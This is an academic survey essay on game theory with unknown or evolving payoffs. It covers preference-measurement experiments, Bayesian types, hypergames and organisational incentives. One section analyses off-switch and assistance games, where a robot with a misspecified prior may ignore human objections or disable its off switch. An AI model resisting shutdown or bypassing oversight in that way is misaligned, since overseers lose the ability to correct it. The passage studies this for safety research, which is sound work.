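If both players are selfish, Up is dominant for Row and Column's best response is Left. But if Column is also risk-neutral and thinks Row will play Up with probability *p*, Left is worth 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) to her and Right is worth 3*p* + 7(1 − *p*), so Left is better only if *p* is above 80%. Across the four games, subjects with a dominant strategy played it only about 75% of the time. A Column player who expected that rate would choose Right, and the experimenters would count her choice as a failure of Nash equilibrium.

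Subjects who knew that others would see their rankings might have misreported them. Brunner and colleagues discouraged this by not describing the games in advance and by giving the games only a one-in-eight chance of determining a subject's payment. Misreporting should have made subjects' later choices contradict their rankings more often, but the rate of dominated choices was about the same in both groups.

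### Making altruism expensive

In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) measured subjects' utilities and beliefs, not only their rankings. He found each subject's expected utilities using reference lotteries that paid either $20 to both players or nothing to either. These utilities can reflect both attitudes to risk and concern for the other player. He also asked subjects how likely they thought the other player was to choose each strategy, so he could check whether each subject's choice was the best one given their own utilities and beliefs.

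One of his experiments used the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game ("take") or let it continue ("pass"), for up to six decisions. Healy varied the money. In two of his versions, the payments to players 1 and 2 were as follows:

| How the game ends | Altruism is cheap | Winner takes nearly all |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at decision 1 | $12, $9 | $15, $1 |
| Player 2 takes at decision 2 | $11, $15 | $1, $15 |
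| Player 1 takes at decision 3 | $17, $14 | $19, $1 |
| Player 2 takes at decision 4 | $16, $20 | $1, $19 |
| Player 1 takes at decision 5 | $22, $19 | $23, $1 |
| Player 2 takes at decision 6 | $21, $25 | $1, $23 |
| Player 2 passes at decision 6 | $27, $24 | $27, $1 |

If both players are selfish, backward induction predicts that player 1 will take at the first decision in both versions. Player 2 would take at decision 6, so player 1 should take at decision 5, and so on back to decision 1.

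In the cheap version, which 54 subjects played, nobody took at any of the first three decisions in the final round. Most often, player 2 ended the game by taking at decision 6. The measured utilities help explain this. A player who passes and sees the other take loses $1 but gives the other $6. Looking at three consecutive decisions at a time, Healy found that in 44% of cases, the player about to move preferred passing whatever happened next. A selfish player who knows that such people are common should pass too. At decision 3, for example, player 1 can take $17 or pass. Passing yields $16 if player 2 then takes, or $22 if player 2 passes and player 1 takes at decision 5, so it is worthwhile if player 2's chance of passing is above 1/6.

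The selfish players' payoffs were thus close to what an ordinary analysis would assume. The prediction failed for them because the other players' payoffs did not fit that assumption, and because the selfish players expected the others to pass. Healy suspects they expected the others to be altruistic, but his evidence is weak, because he asked only for a best guess at the opponent's utilities and most people guessed that the opponent was like themselves.

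The winner-take-all version makes altruism expensive, which removes most of the scope for it. Among its 62 subjects, the share of cases in which a player preferred to pass regardless of what happened next fell to 9%. Player 1 took immediately in 68% of the final-round games, and no game went past the third decision. Healy concludes that backward induction does quite well when the players have the payoffs it assumes.

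But the change in the money also affected selfish players. With the new amounts, passing at decision 1 risks $14 to gain $4, so a risk-neutral selfish player would pass only if they thought the other player was at least 78% likely to pass. People who had never heard of backward induction might take the money for that reason. Healy also cites García-Pola and colleagues (2020), who varied the payments in centipede games without measuring preferences. They found that theories based on social preferences explained little of the behaviour, and that theories of noisy choice or limited reasoning among selfish players fitted better.

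### Cooperating against one's own ranking

Measured preferences did less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Healy's 150 subjects played it once, for the same amounts of money as in his 2011 experiment. Just over 30% cooperated. The measured utilities made defection dominant for 68% of subjects. A further 20% preferred to match the other player, and about 10% preferred to cooperate whatever the other did. The choices of the 144 subjects whose answers favoured one strategy were as follows:

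| Better choice by the subject's own utilities and beliefs | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 24 | 13 |
| **Defect** | 21 | 86 |

Of the 45 cooperators, 24 made the best choice given their utilities and beliefs. Of the other 21, 18 had given utilities that made defection dominant. False beliefs about the other player can't explain those 18 choices, because whatever the other player did, cooperating would bring an outcome they had ranked no higher than the one from defecting, and usually lower.

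Healy's preferred explanation is that these people value cooperating itself, apart from the money it brings to anyone. By Binmore's rule, that motive belongs in the payoffs, so the measured utilities were incomplete and the 18 may not have been irrational. But critics could call this explanation empty if the motive is added only after seeing them cooperate. Some of the data also suggest ordinary mistakes, since six of the 14 subjects whose utilities made cooperation dominant defected, which a taste for cooperating can't explain.

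In another of Healy's games, social preferences hardly mattered. If Row played Up, Column got $15 from Right and $5 from Left. If Row played Down, Column got $1 from Right and $10 from Left. Up was dominant for a selfish Row, and all 75 Row players chose it. Among the Column players, 67 had selfish utilities and were confident enough that Row would play Up to make Right their best response, but 14 of them played Left. Healy thinks they wanted to avoid any risk of ending up with $1. When other subjects saw Row's move before choosing, 28 out of 30 Column players chose Right. The analyst would have had the payoffs about right in both versions, and the players' beliefs were accurate, yet about a fifth of the 67 chose the worse strategy when they couldn't see Row's move.

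Healy found something similar in a game with two equilibria, one better for Row and the other better for Column. Given their beliefs, 53 selfish Column players should have chosen the action for Row's preferred equilibrium, but 27 of them chose the action for their own. Half of the 53 were at least 90% sure that Row would play for the equilibrium Row preferred. People who chose against their utilities and beliefs in one game were no more likely to do so in another, so the analyst can't set aside a group of irrational players.

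### Public goods in Konstanz

In a public-goods experiment, people decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. In *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*, Wolff (2013) put people in groups of three, gave each person €20, multiplied each group's fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the members. Each euro contributed paid 50 cents to every member and left the contributor 50 cents worse off, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

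Before this game, Wolff asked participants what they would contribute in response to each combination of contributions by two other people. He treated the answers as their best responses and used them to calculate the equilibria for each new group. Most of the 236 participants he analysed saw the answers of the others in their group before contributing, and some could also press a button to see all the equilibria in which nobody randomised. Wolff calculates that participants would not have profited from posing as cooperative to attract contributions. Even a selfish participant who knew which answers the others would see could expect to give up 40 cents to gain 38.

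About 80% of participants chose a best response to what they believed the others would contribute. But a third of these beliefs fit none of the equilibria, and most were wrong about what the others then did. The button made no meaningful difference. In groups where the only equilibrium was for nobody to contribute, as many as a third of participants seemed to expect substantial contributions even from people whose answers showed that they never contributed, and who almost always gave nothing. Although Wolff had measured the preferences and shown them to the players, the prediction still failed because many players' beliefs were false.

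Wolff's 2025 study is more favourable to Nash equilibrium. It uses answers from one set of participants to predict how much other people will contribute. Suppose a quarter of the population never contributes, half match whatever the other person gives, and a quarter match up to 1 unit but never give 2. Wolff pairs everyone with everyone else and, where a pair has several equilibria, picks the one that is best for both. Two full matchers each give 2, both people give 0 if either is a free rider, and people in the remaining pairs each give 1. The method therefore predicts that 43.75% of people will give nothing, 31.25% will give 1 and 25% will give 2.

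Wolff tested predictions of this kind on eight sets of data, six of them from other researchers. In the two-player experiments, the predictions were more accurate than the selfish prediction, the Fehr–Schmidt model with its original parameters, and a model by Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard designed for public-goods experiments. With three players, Wolff's method and Arifovic and Ledyard's model did about equally well. Wolff's method had an average squared error of 0.0115, so it typically missed the share of people choosing a given contribution by about 11 percentage points. It was particularly accurate when participants had seen their partner's answers, and it was also more accurate for people who felt sure what their partner would do.

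Wolff concludes that the standard prediction fails in two-player public-goods experiments mainly because it assumes the wrong preferences, and less because players don't know each other's preferences. Healy's earlier experiments had suggested that a large part of the problem was that players disagreed about which game they were playing. Both conclusions may be right, because Wolff was predicting how many people would choose each contribution, and errors about individuals can cancel out in such a forecast. If half of those expected to give nothing give €15, and an equal number of those expected to give €15 give nothing, the forecast is still perfect.

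Wolff's method also relies on less theory than Healy's. Healy measured how people valued outcomes and then worked out their best responses, whereas Wolff measured the responses directly. Wolff's method can therefore capture reciprocity, which the utilities Healy measured may leave out. But the answers apply only to the game in which he collected them, so an analyst who changed the return on contributions would have to ask everyone again.

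Wolff asked 152 participants the same questions about their preferences three times in one session. By his criterion, 57% of them gave answers that varied too much to count as settled preferences. An analyst who measured their preferences only once would have worked out the wrong best responses for some participants.

### What the questions change and what they miss

Healy discusses two obstacles to measuring preferences before play, one of which is that the questions may change how people play. His subjects in the simultaneous games answered the questions on the same page as the game, so he ran those games again with 60 new subjects and no questions. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma hardly changed, at 33% without questions and 30% with them. He also repeated two versions of the centipede game without questions and found no significant difference.

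The exception was the game with two rival equilibria, where 93% of Row players went for the equilibrium they preferred when they were asked questions, compared with 63% when they were not. This was the only difference that remained significant after Healy corrected for the number of tests he had run.

Healy assumes that questions make people think harder, so ordinary experiments should contain at least as much irrational play as his. The data give some reason to doubt this. In the game where Column risked ending up with $1, 25% of Column players chose Left with questions, but only 7% (two people out of 30) did without them. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from Healy's assumption. The questions may have drawn attention to the $1.

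The other obstacle is that people care about more than outcomes. Healy assumes that they care how much money each player gets but not which choices led to it, an assumption he calls consequentialism. To show how it can fail, he describes a game in which Row gets $5 for certain by playing Up. If she plays Down, she gets $100 if Column plays Left and $5 if Column plays Right. Column gets $5 in every case. Row misses the $100 through her own choice if she plays Up and Column plays Left, and through Column's choice if she plays Down and Column plays Right. The money is the same in both cases, but Row may well feel differently about them.

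Healy doubts that anyone can measure such feelings with proper incentives. To give Row a reason to answer truthfully about playing Up, the experimenter would sometimes have to make her play Up and pay her the result. If Column knew this, he would change his view of what Row was likely to do, and the game would no longer be the one the experimenter wanted to study. Asking about sums of money avoids the problem, but it leaves out what seems to have mattered to Falk and colleagues' responders.

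Healy may have found a violation of consequentialism in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moved first. Second movers whose partner had defected reported more selfish utilities for the same four outcomes than those whose partner had cooperated. Many had apparently waited to see the move before answering, although Healy had meant to measure a fixed ranking of the outcomes.

### How much the right payoffs repair

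In Healy's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, 45 of the 144 subjects cooperated. An analyst who assumed that all the subjects were selfish would predict that everyone would defect and would be wrong about those 45. An analyst who used each subject's measured utilities and beliefs would correctly predict 24 of the 45 cooperators, but would miss the other 21 and wrongly expect 13 defectors to cooperate. That makes 34 errors instead of 45, so by this rough count, measuring preferences and beliefs removes about a quarter of the errors. Healy says that social preferences explain 53% of cooperation, but this figure makes the improvement look larger because it counts only the cooperators.

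Correct payoffs might repair more than a quarter of the failure, because the measured payoffs may be incomplete. If all 18 people who cooperated when defection was dominant valued the act of cooperating, correct payoffs would leave only 16 errors and repair nearly two thirds of the failure. If they were making mistakes, the estimate stays at a quarter. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

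The proportion of apparent mistakes that can be explained by correcting the payoffs varies greatly between games. In the cheap version of the centipede game, a selfish analysis treats every pass as a mistake. Healy could check 244 of these passes and, judging three decisions at a time, found that 211 (about 86%) were best responses to the player's measured utilities and beliefs, although part of that figure is due to beliefs rather than payoffs. In the game where Column risked ending up with $1, over 90% of Column players had selfish preferences, so correcting the payoffs explains almost none of the apparent mistakes.

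## Choosing when the objective is uncertain or still forming

Healy and Wolff were able to ask people about their preferences before play. Outside the laboratory, players often don't know what the others want, and some don't know what they want themselves. They choose anyway, which seems to count against settling payoffs first, but whether it does depends on who has to know the payoffs and when.

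### Unknown payoffs as types

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) analyses games whose players don't know each other's payoffs. Row's choice in such a game depends on what he thinks Column's payoffs are, what he thinks she believes about his, what he thinks she thinks he believes about hers, and so on without end.

Harsanyi avoids this regress by writing down a larger game. Each player has several possible types, and a type specifies the player's payoffs and what the player knows about the others. A lottery assigns the types at the start. Each player learns only their own type, but everyone knows the odds. The players are then uncertain about the lottery's result rather than the game's rules, so an analyst can use standard methods.

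Suppose each player in the dollar table is independently selfish with probability *s* and otherwise dislikes inequality, with the α of 1 and β of 1/2 used earlier. A strategy now specifies an action for each type. As before, selfish types defect, and inequality-averse types cooperate only if the other player is more than 8/9 likely to cooperate. That likelihood is at most 1 − *s*, when all inequality-averse types cooperate, so cooperation requires *s* to be below 1/9.

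If 5% of people are selfish, there is an equilibrium in which averse types cooperate, another in which everyone defects, and a third in which averse types randomise. If 20% are selfish, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Yet in 64% of pairs neither player is selfish, and both would have preferred mutual cooperation.

Neither player in this example knows the other's payoffs, but the analyst still had to specify a full set of payoffs for each type, including an attitude to risk. Harsanyi notes that players may not know each other's attitudes to risk even if they know that everyone prefers more money to less.

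The analyst also needs the joint distribution of types, not just the share of selfish people. Suppose 20% of people are selfish, but an averse player still has a 95% chance of facing another averse player. Averse types can then cooperate in equilibrium again. The players also have to know this distribution, and the analyst has to choose a solution concept and, with 5% selfish, one of three equilibria.

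Players don't need to know each other's payoffs before choosing a strategy, but the analyst still has to write down payoffs and probabilities for every type the players consider possible.

### Players with different pictures of the game

In Harsanyi's games, players know what they are uncertain about. Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to describe players who see the game differently and, in the simplest version, don't realise it. Each player chooses by analysing the game as he or she sees it. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) explains that these analyses usually rely on rankings of the outcomes, because precise payoffs are hard to assign in real conflicts.

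*Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) gives an example in which player 1 thinks the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and player 2 thinks it is Chicken, where both players do worst if neither gives way. If we call the two actions "give way" and "stand firm", the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first.

| Outcome | Player 1's picture | Player 2's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
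| Only player 1 stands firm | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Only player 2 stands firm | 1, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Both stand firm | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player is right about their own payoffs but wrong about the other's. Standing firm is player 1's dominant strategy. Player 2 sees two pure-strategy equilibria, each with exactly one player standing firm. If she expects player 1 to give way, she stands firm, so both players do, which is the outcome she likes least. Player 1 is not surprised, because he expected both of them to stand firm.

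An analyst who looked for a Nash equilibrium in both players' true payoffs would wrongly predict that player 2 gives way, because player 1 stands firm in the true game and giving way is player 2's best response. True payoffs are therefore not enough to predict the outcome of a hypergame. The analyst still needs payoffs, and now needs four rankings instead of two: each player's own, and what each thinks the other's is.

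Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, applied the method to a case in oil shipping. They found that decisions that looked stupid in a conventional game were rational given what the players had perceived and known. An analyst who ignored the misperceptions might have tried to explain those decisions by changing the payoffs.

Sasaki and Kijima prove that an analyst can convert any simple hypergame into a game with types. In their example, each player gets one type for each picture of the game, and each type is certain that the other player shares its picture. The main equilibrium concepts then select the same actions in both models. But no lottery known to both players could give them these beliefs and also produce the pair of types they actually have, because each player gives the other's actual type zero probability.

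The conversion can also make a player seem to have considered and dismissed an action she never thought of. If player 2's picture of the game omits an action that player 1 could take, the converted game includes it but gives player 1 an extremely low payoff for it. As Sasaki and Kijima point out, someone who had never thought of the action might completely revise her view of the game if she saw player 1 take it. Trencsenyi and colleagues connect this kind of unawareness with a well-known hypergame analysis of the fall of France.

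### Choosing ends and means together

The players so far have at least known their own preferences. The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that officials do. In *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), he imagines an administrator responsible for inflation policy. The administrator could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth giving up for another, and then compare all possible policies. Or he could aim mainly to keep prices level, keep a few other goals in mind and ignore most other values for now.

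Lindblom thinks the first method is usually impossible, both because it would take too much work and because people often can't say how they would trade one value against another until they face particular policies. Suppose one budget would bring 3% inflation and 6% unemployment, and another would bring 4% inflation and 5% unemployment. The administrator may have no general view about how much inflation is worth a point of unemployment, but he can compare these two budgets. If he prefers the second, he is choosing a policy and at the same time deciding that cutting unemployment from 6% to 5% is worth an extra point of inflation.

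According to the course notes *"Muddling Through"?*, means and ends are not distinct, so analysing policies as means to given ends is often inappropriate or of limited use. On this view, the usual test of a good policy is that various analysts agree on it, even if they don't agree that it is the best means to an agreed objective. The notes also say that the method neglects important outcomes, alternative policies and values.

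Lindblom's argument refutes the claim that outcomes must be completely ranked before anyone looks at the options, but not the weaker conclusion reached earlier, which requires only enough knowledge of the payoffs to determine the answer. The administrator can choose well if he can rank the outcomes of the budgets in front of him. A trade union that wants to predict his choice is worse off, because the ranking it needs may not exist until he compares the budgets. The union could treat his possible rankings as types, but it would have to guess how likely each one is.

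Agreement on a policy is also a poor predictor of later agreement. Two analysts who support the same budget, one to protect savers and the other to protect jobs, may disagree once a third budget is proposed. Similarly, the players made the same choices until they had the option to burn money.

### Goals that come from acting

James March, who studied organisations, objected in *The Technology of Foolishness* (1971) to the assumption that purposes exist before action. He observed that we don't assume this about children, since parents make them try things partly so that they will develop better wants. March thought adults and organisations should sometimes do the same. He recommended a kind of playfulness, in which people temporarily stop demanding consistency of themselves and treat their goals as hypotheses that experience may change. In a 1978 article, he described rational choice as depending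 on two guesses, one about an action's consequences and one about how the person will feel about them when they come.

Suppose a woman joins a choir to meet people and finds after a year that she loves singing. An analyst who fixed her payoffs on the first evening would wrongly predict that she will leave when her friends do. March's argument therefore counts against any version of "payoffs first" that assumes the objective is already settled and only has to be discovered. To analyse the choir member's choices, the analyst needs at least a model of how her tastes might change.

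March doesn't supply that model, which limits what his view can replace. If an analyst waits to see what she comes to want and then says she was discovering her goals, the analyst is filling in her payoffs after the fact. March's view may still be good advice for her, because someone who expects her tastes to develop has a reason to try things she doesn't yet want.

The economist David Kreps made one such reason precise in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). His agent chooses a menu now and an item from it later, without yet knowing what he will want. Suppose he must book a restaurant for next week, and thinks he is equally likely to value fish at 10 and steak at 4, or steak at 10 and fish at 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to him on average. One that serves both is worth 10, because he can choose once he knows his mood, so he should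 give up as much as 3 to keep both options. If he already knew which dish he would prefer, adding the other to the menu would be worth nothing to him.

Kreps doesn't start from moods and probabilities. He starts from preferences over menus and, for finitely many items, imposes two conditions besides completeness and transitivity:

1. Adding items to a menu never makes it worse.
2. If adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either.

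He proves that these conditions hold exactly when the agent acts as if he values a menu *A* at

*V*(*A*) = Σₛ maxₐ *U*(*a*, *s*)

where *s* runs over possible future tastes and *a* over the items in *A*. The probabilities are already inside *U*, and choices among menus can't separate them from the utilities. A mood with a probability of 1/2 and payoffs of 10 and 4 contributes exactly as much as one with a probability of 1/4 and payoffs of 20 and 8.

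An agent can therefore choose rationally without knowing what he will want. He still needs a ranking of menus, so Kreps still assumes payoffs, but at the earlier stage of choosing a menu. The choir member may lack even that ranking if singing for its own sake hasn't occurred to her. Kreps's first condition also excludes people such as the dieter who takes a detour to avoid the bakery. He prefers the smaller menu because he can foresee his later taste and doesn't want to act on it.

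### A robot that doesn't know its objective

Some AI researchers propose deliberately making a machine uncertain about its objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot share the same payoffs, but only the human knows them. The robot has to learn them, mainly from what the human does. Researchers also call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because it makes inferring rewards from behaviour a game that both sides play.

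Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this approach to ask when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the human, or switch itself off. It can also defer, by announcing the action and letting the human decide whether to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the robot gives the action a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 of being worth −10. The human knows which it is. With a human who presses the wrong button at a rate of *e*, the robot's options are worth:

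| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

If the human never errs, deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. If she sometimes errs, deferring is still better as long as *e* is below 0.4. At an *e* of 0.5, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 1.

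The robot benefits from deferring only because it is uncertain and can learn from the human's decision. Harsanyi lets players replace a payoff that nobody knows with its average, and a robot could do the same if it had no way to learn more. But a robot that treated the action as worth exactly 2, the uncertain robot's average, would gain nothing from deferring to a perfect human and would get only 2(1 − *e*) from deferring to an imperfect one, so it would bypass her if there were any chance of a mistake.

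Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. They also study humans who err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

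Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The more uncertain the robot is, the more reason it has to defer to her, provided that her decisions track the action's value. The paper's example of a human who shouldn't have the switch is a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

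Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can lead it to defer when acting would be better. Suppose the action has a 1% chance of being bad, but the designer makes the robot treat that chance as 40%. If the human errs 20% of the time, the robot defers and produces 7.9 on average, when acting would have produced 9.8.

The designer must still fix the robot's objective, which is to maximise the human's payoffs, before the robot chooses anything. The robot is uncertain what those payoffs are, just as Row was uncertain of Column's type, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses Harsanyi's method to treat them as a draw by nature. The proposal is a reason not to write the robot's payoffs down as known numbers, but the designer must also supply a list of possible payoffs, their probabilities and a model of how the human errs.

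### When the prior leaves out the truth

That list is the weak point. Let *r* be the probability the robot assigns to the action being worth −10, with +10 as the only alternative. Acting is worth 10 − 20*r* and deferring is worth 10 − 10*r* − 10*e*, so the robot prefers deferring to acting only if *r* is greater than *e*, the probability that the human makes a mistake.

Suppose the action is worth −10, the human errs 5% of the time, and she can object before the robot decides. A robot with an *r* of 1% would have acted without consulting her. After one objection, Bayes' rule raises *r* to about 16%, and the robot defers. But if the designer's list contains only objectives under which the action is good, *r* stays at zero however many times she objects. The robot must attribute every objection to error, so it acts anyway and does the harm she was trying to prevent. Player 2 in the hypergame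 had the same problem, since she was certain that player 1's actual payoffs were impossible.

Ryan Carey made this criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), giving examples in which mistakes in the robot's reward model remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related worry the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot expects to learn nothing more from the human's decisions, it no longer has a reason to defer to her. That would be harmless if it had learned the right payoffs, but a robot with the wrong list of payoffs would become just as confident.

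Giving every objective some probability helps in the example above, but only because the robot also had the human's error rate right. If it thinks she errs half the time, it learns nothing from an objection, and *r* stays at 1%. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, since the robot can't work out from behaviour alone what counts as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further gap in their model, where the human is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

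Carey proposes making obedience depend on less, such as one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a correct prior over everything people might want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also relies less on learning. It specifies a small set of utilities for the robot in advance, including a penalty tied to whether the off switch still works, and shows that they are enough for the robot to accept correction in a version of the game where neither side sees everything. This brings back "payoffs first" for the part of the objective that concerns the switch. Designers can probably describe a working switch more reliably than everything a person values, though they could get that wrong too.

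Other recent work changes what each side knows. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a message about her preferences. When she isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her payoffs. The proof assumes that both sides know the prior, which the paper concedes is unlikely in practice.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, add a second robot. Two robots that both want what the human wants can still conflict if they disagree about what that is. When the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, one of them may become more inclined to ask for supervision as the human becomes less rational. In the ±10 example with a single robot, by contrast, a higher human error rate only made deferring less attractive.

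All these models allow for uncertainty about which payoffs the human has, but they assume that she has a complete set for the robot to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the true utility function doesn't exist. The same difficulty arises with Lindblom's administrator and March's adults, who haven't yet formed the ranking that the robot would be trying to learn. The robot might also influence that ranking through the options it presents.

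*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* responds by dropping the requirement that the human be able to compare any two outcomes. That seems right for such people, but it removes part of the original argument for deferring. If the human can't say whether she prefers the action to stopping, neither answer is a mistake, so she has no error rate *e* and the robot can't use 6 − 10*e* to calculate the value of deferring to her.

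## Stated goals and rewarded goals in people and organisations

The robot in the off-switch models learns from one human with one set of payoffs, but an analyst who studies a company or a university has several candidates for its objective. People use the word "goal" for what an agent says it wants, what it sincerely intends, what its pay or promotions reward, and what its choices advance.

### Four predictions about one appointment

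Suppose a university department has one lectureship to fill and four finalists: the best teacher, the most published researcher, an all-rounder who comes second in both teaching and publications, and a former colleague of someone on the appointments panel. A different finalist is the best choice under each sense of "goal".

| Sense of "goal" | What the analyst knows | Predicted appointment |
|---|---|---|
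| Professed | On its website, the department promises to put students first | The best teacher |
| Intended | In private, panel members sincerely say they want someone good at both jobs | The all-rounder |
| Rewarded | The university funds departments according to how many papers they publish | The most published researcher |
| Promoted by choices | In five of the last six appointments, the panel chose somebody's former colleague | The former colleague |

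An organisation's stated and rewarded goals can differ without anyone being a hypocrite, because different people can shape them. For example, a publicity officer may write the website, while the finance office designs the funding formula and a panel selects candidates. Panel members may also mean what they say but still favour familiar candidates when they have only an hour to decide.

The record of choices is closest to what game theorists mean by an objective but, like any revealed preference, it can have more than one explanation. The panel may favour its friends, or it may distrust references and prefer people whose work it has seen. If an outsider taught in the department for a term and did well, only a panel that distrusted references would consider her.

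### Hoping for one thing and paying for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr made the gap between hopes and rewards famous in a 1975 article. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), starts by observing that most organisms find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to, often to the exclusion of everything else. In one of Kerr's examples, society hopes that academics won't neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications. An academic who neglects her students may therefore be responding sensibly to her situation, and reminding her that teaching matters won't change what she is rewarded for.

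Kerr blames this partly on managers' preference for simple, countable measures and easily visible behaviour. A promotion committee can easily count papers, but it can't easily see how much chemistry a student has learned. Kerr also allows for hypocrisy, since some people who reward A want A and only claim to hope for B. An analyst might distinguish a mistake from hypocrisy by watching whether a university changes its promotion rules after somebody points out the neglected teaching, since a university that had made a mistake would have a reason to change them.

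Rewarding A while hoping for B may also be deliberate. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations, including those Kerr criticises, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. For example, a university might pay for papers because it would otherwise get too few, and rely on professional pride to maintain the quality of teaching. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) complains that much of the accounting literature after Kerr reduced the reward system to incentive pay and ignored the other ways companies influence behaviour. An analyst who looked only at the bonus formula would miss those influences too.

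### How a small bonus can take over

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model an employee who has several tasks. In a simple version, a lecturer spends *r* hours a week on research and *q* hours on teaching. The university can measure her research but not her teaching, so it pays a salary *w* plus a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of research. She has no preference between the tasks, and she is happy to work 40 hours in total, beyond which each extra hour is more tiring than the last. Her payoff is

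*w* + *br* − (*r* + *q* − 40)²/2

If there is no bonus, she works 40 hours and doesn't care how she divides them, so she may as well do what the university asks, which might be 20 hours each of teaching and research. Now suppose *b* is positive. Moving an hour from teaching to research earns her *b* without changing her total hours, so she will keep moving hours until she does no teaching.

This holds for any positive bonus. The size of the bonus affects only how many hours she works each week, because she works until *b* no longer compensates her for another hour, which happens at 40 + *b* hours. With a bonus of 1, she works 41 hours, all of them on research. If the university needs both tasks done, it does better with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their employees respond strongly to incentive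 pay. An employer can also split the job, paying one person a bonus for the measured work and another a fixed wage for the rest.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same energy. If research and teaching tired her separately, a bonus for research would not affect the effort she puts into teaching, and if research made her lectures easier to prepare, the bonus might increase that effort. Luck in getting papers published doesn't affect how she divides her time, as long as the amount of luck doesn't depend on her hours.

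It also matters that she doesn't care about teaching for its own sake. Suppose instead that she enjoys it, but less with each additional hour, so that when she teaches *q* hours, a little more is worth 6 − 0.2*q* per hour to her. She then shifts time to research only until another hour of teaching is worth as much to her as the bonus *b*, so 6 − 0.2*q* = *b*, which gives *q* = 30 − 5*b*.

| Bonus per hour of research | Hours of teaching | Hours of research | Total |
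|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 42 |
| 4 | 10 | 34 | 44 |
| 6 | 0 | 46 | 46 |

The bonus still draws time away from teaching, but it has to reach 6 before teaching gets no time at all. Anyone who writes a reward function for an artificial agent has a similar problem with whatever the function leaves out.

Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer tested an incentive of this kind in rural Kenya, in a trial published in 2010. They randomly chose 50 of 100 primary schools for a two-year scheme that offered teachers prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary for their pupils' exam results. The prize formula gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exams, to stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away.

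Pupils in the chosen schools did better on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but not on other exams, and they didn't keep their advantage after the scheme ended. More of the enrolled pupils sat the exams, though just as many dropped out of school. Teachers ran more exam-preparation sessions, but they were absent as often as before, set no more homework and taught in much the same way. Since the schools were picked at random, the prizes are the likely cause of the difference. Teachers put their extra effort into what the prize formula rewarded, as the model predicts. But their attendance and the homework they set didn't get worse, so exam preparation may not have taken effort away from either.

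### What a statement of goals can convey

A new lecturer could ask how much teaching will count towards promotion, but whether she should believe the answer depends on how the university wants her to respond to it.

Let *t*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the promotions committee will actually give to teaching. The university knows *t*, while the lecturer considers every value equally likely. She wants to spend a share *t* of her time on teaching, but the university wants her to spend *t* + *g*, because it hopes for more teaching than it will reward. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share she chooses and the share that side wants. The university can say anything without penalty and she can't check it, so game theorists would call its statements cheap talk.

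If *g* is zero, the university can tell her the exact weight and she can believe it. If *g* is positive, exact announcements can't work, because the university would add *g* to every one if she took them at face value. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, prove that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value.

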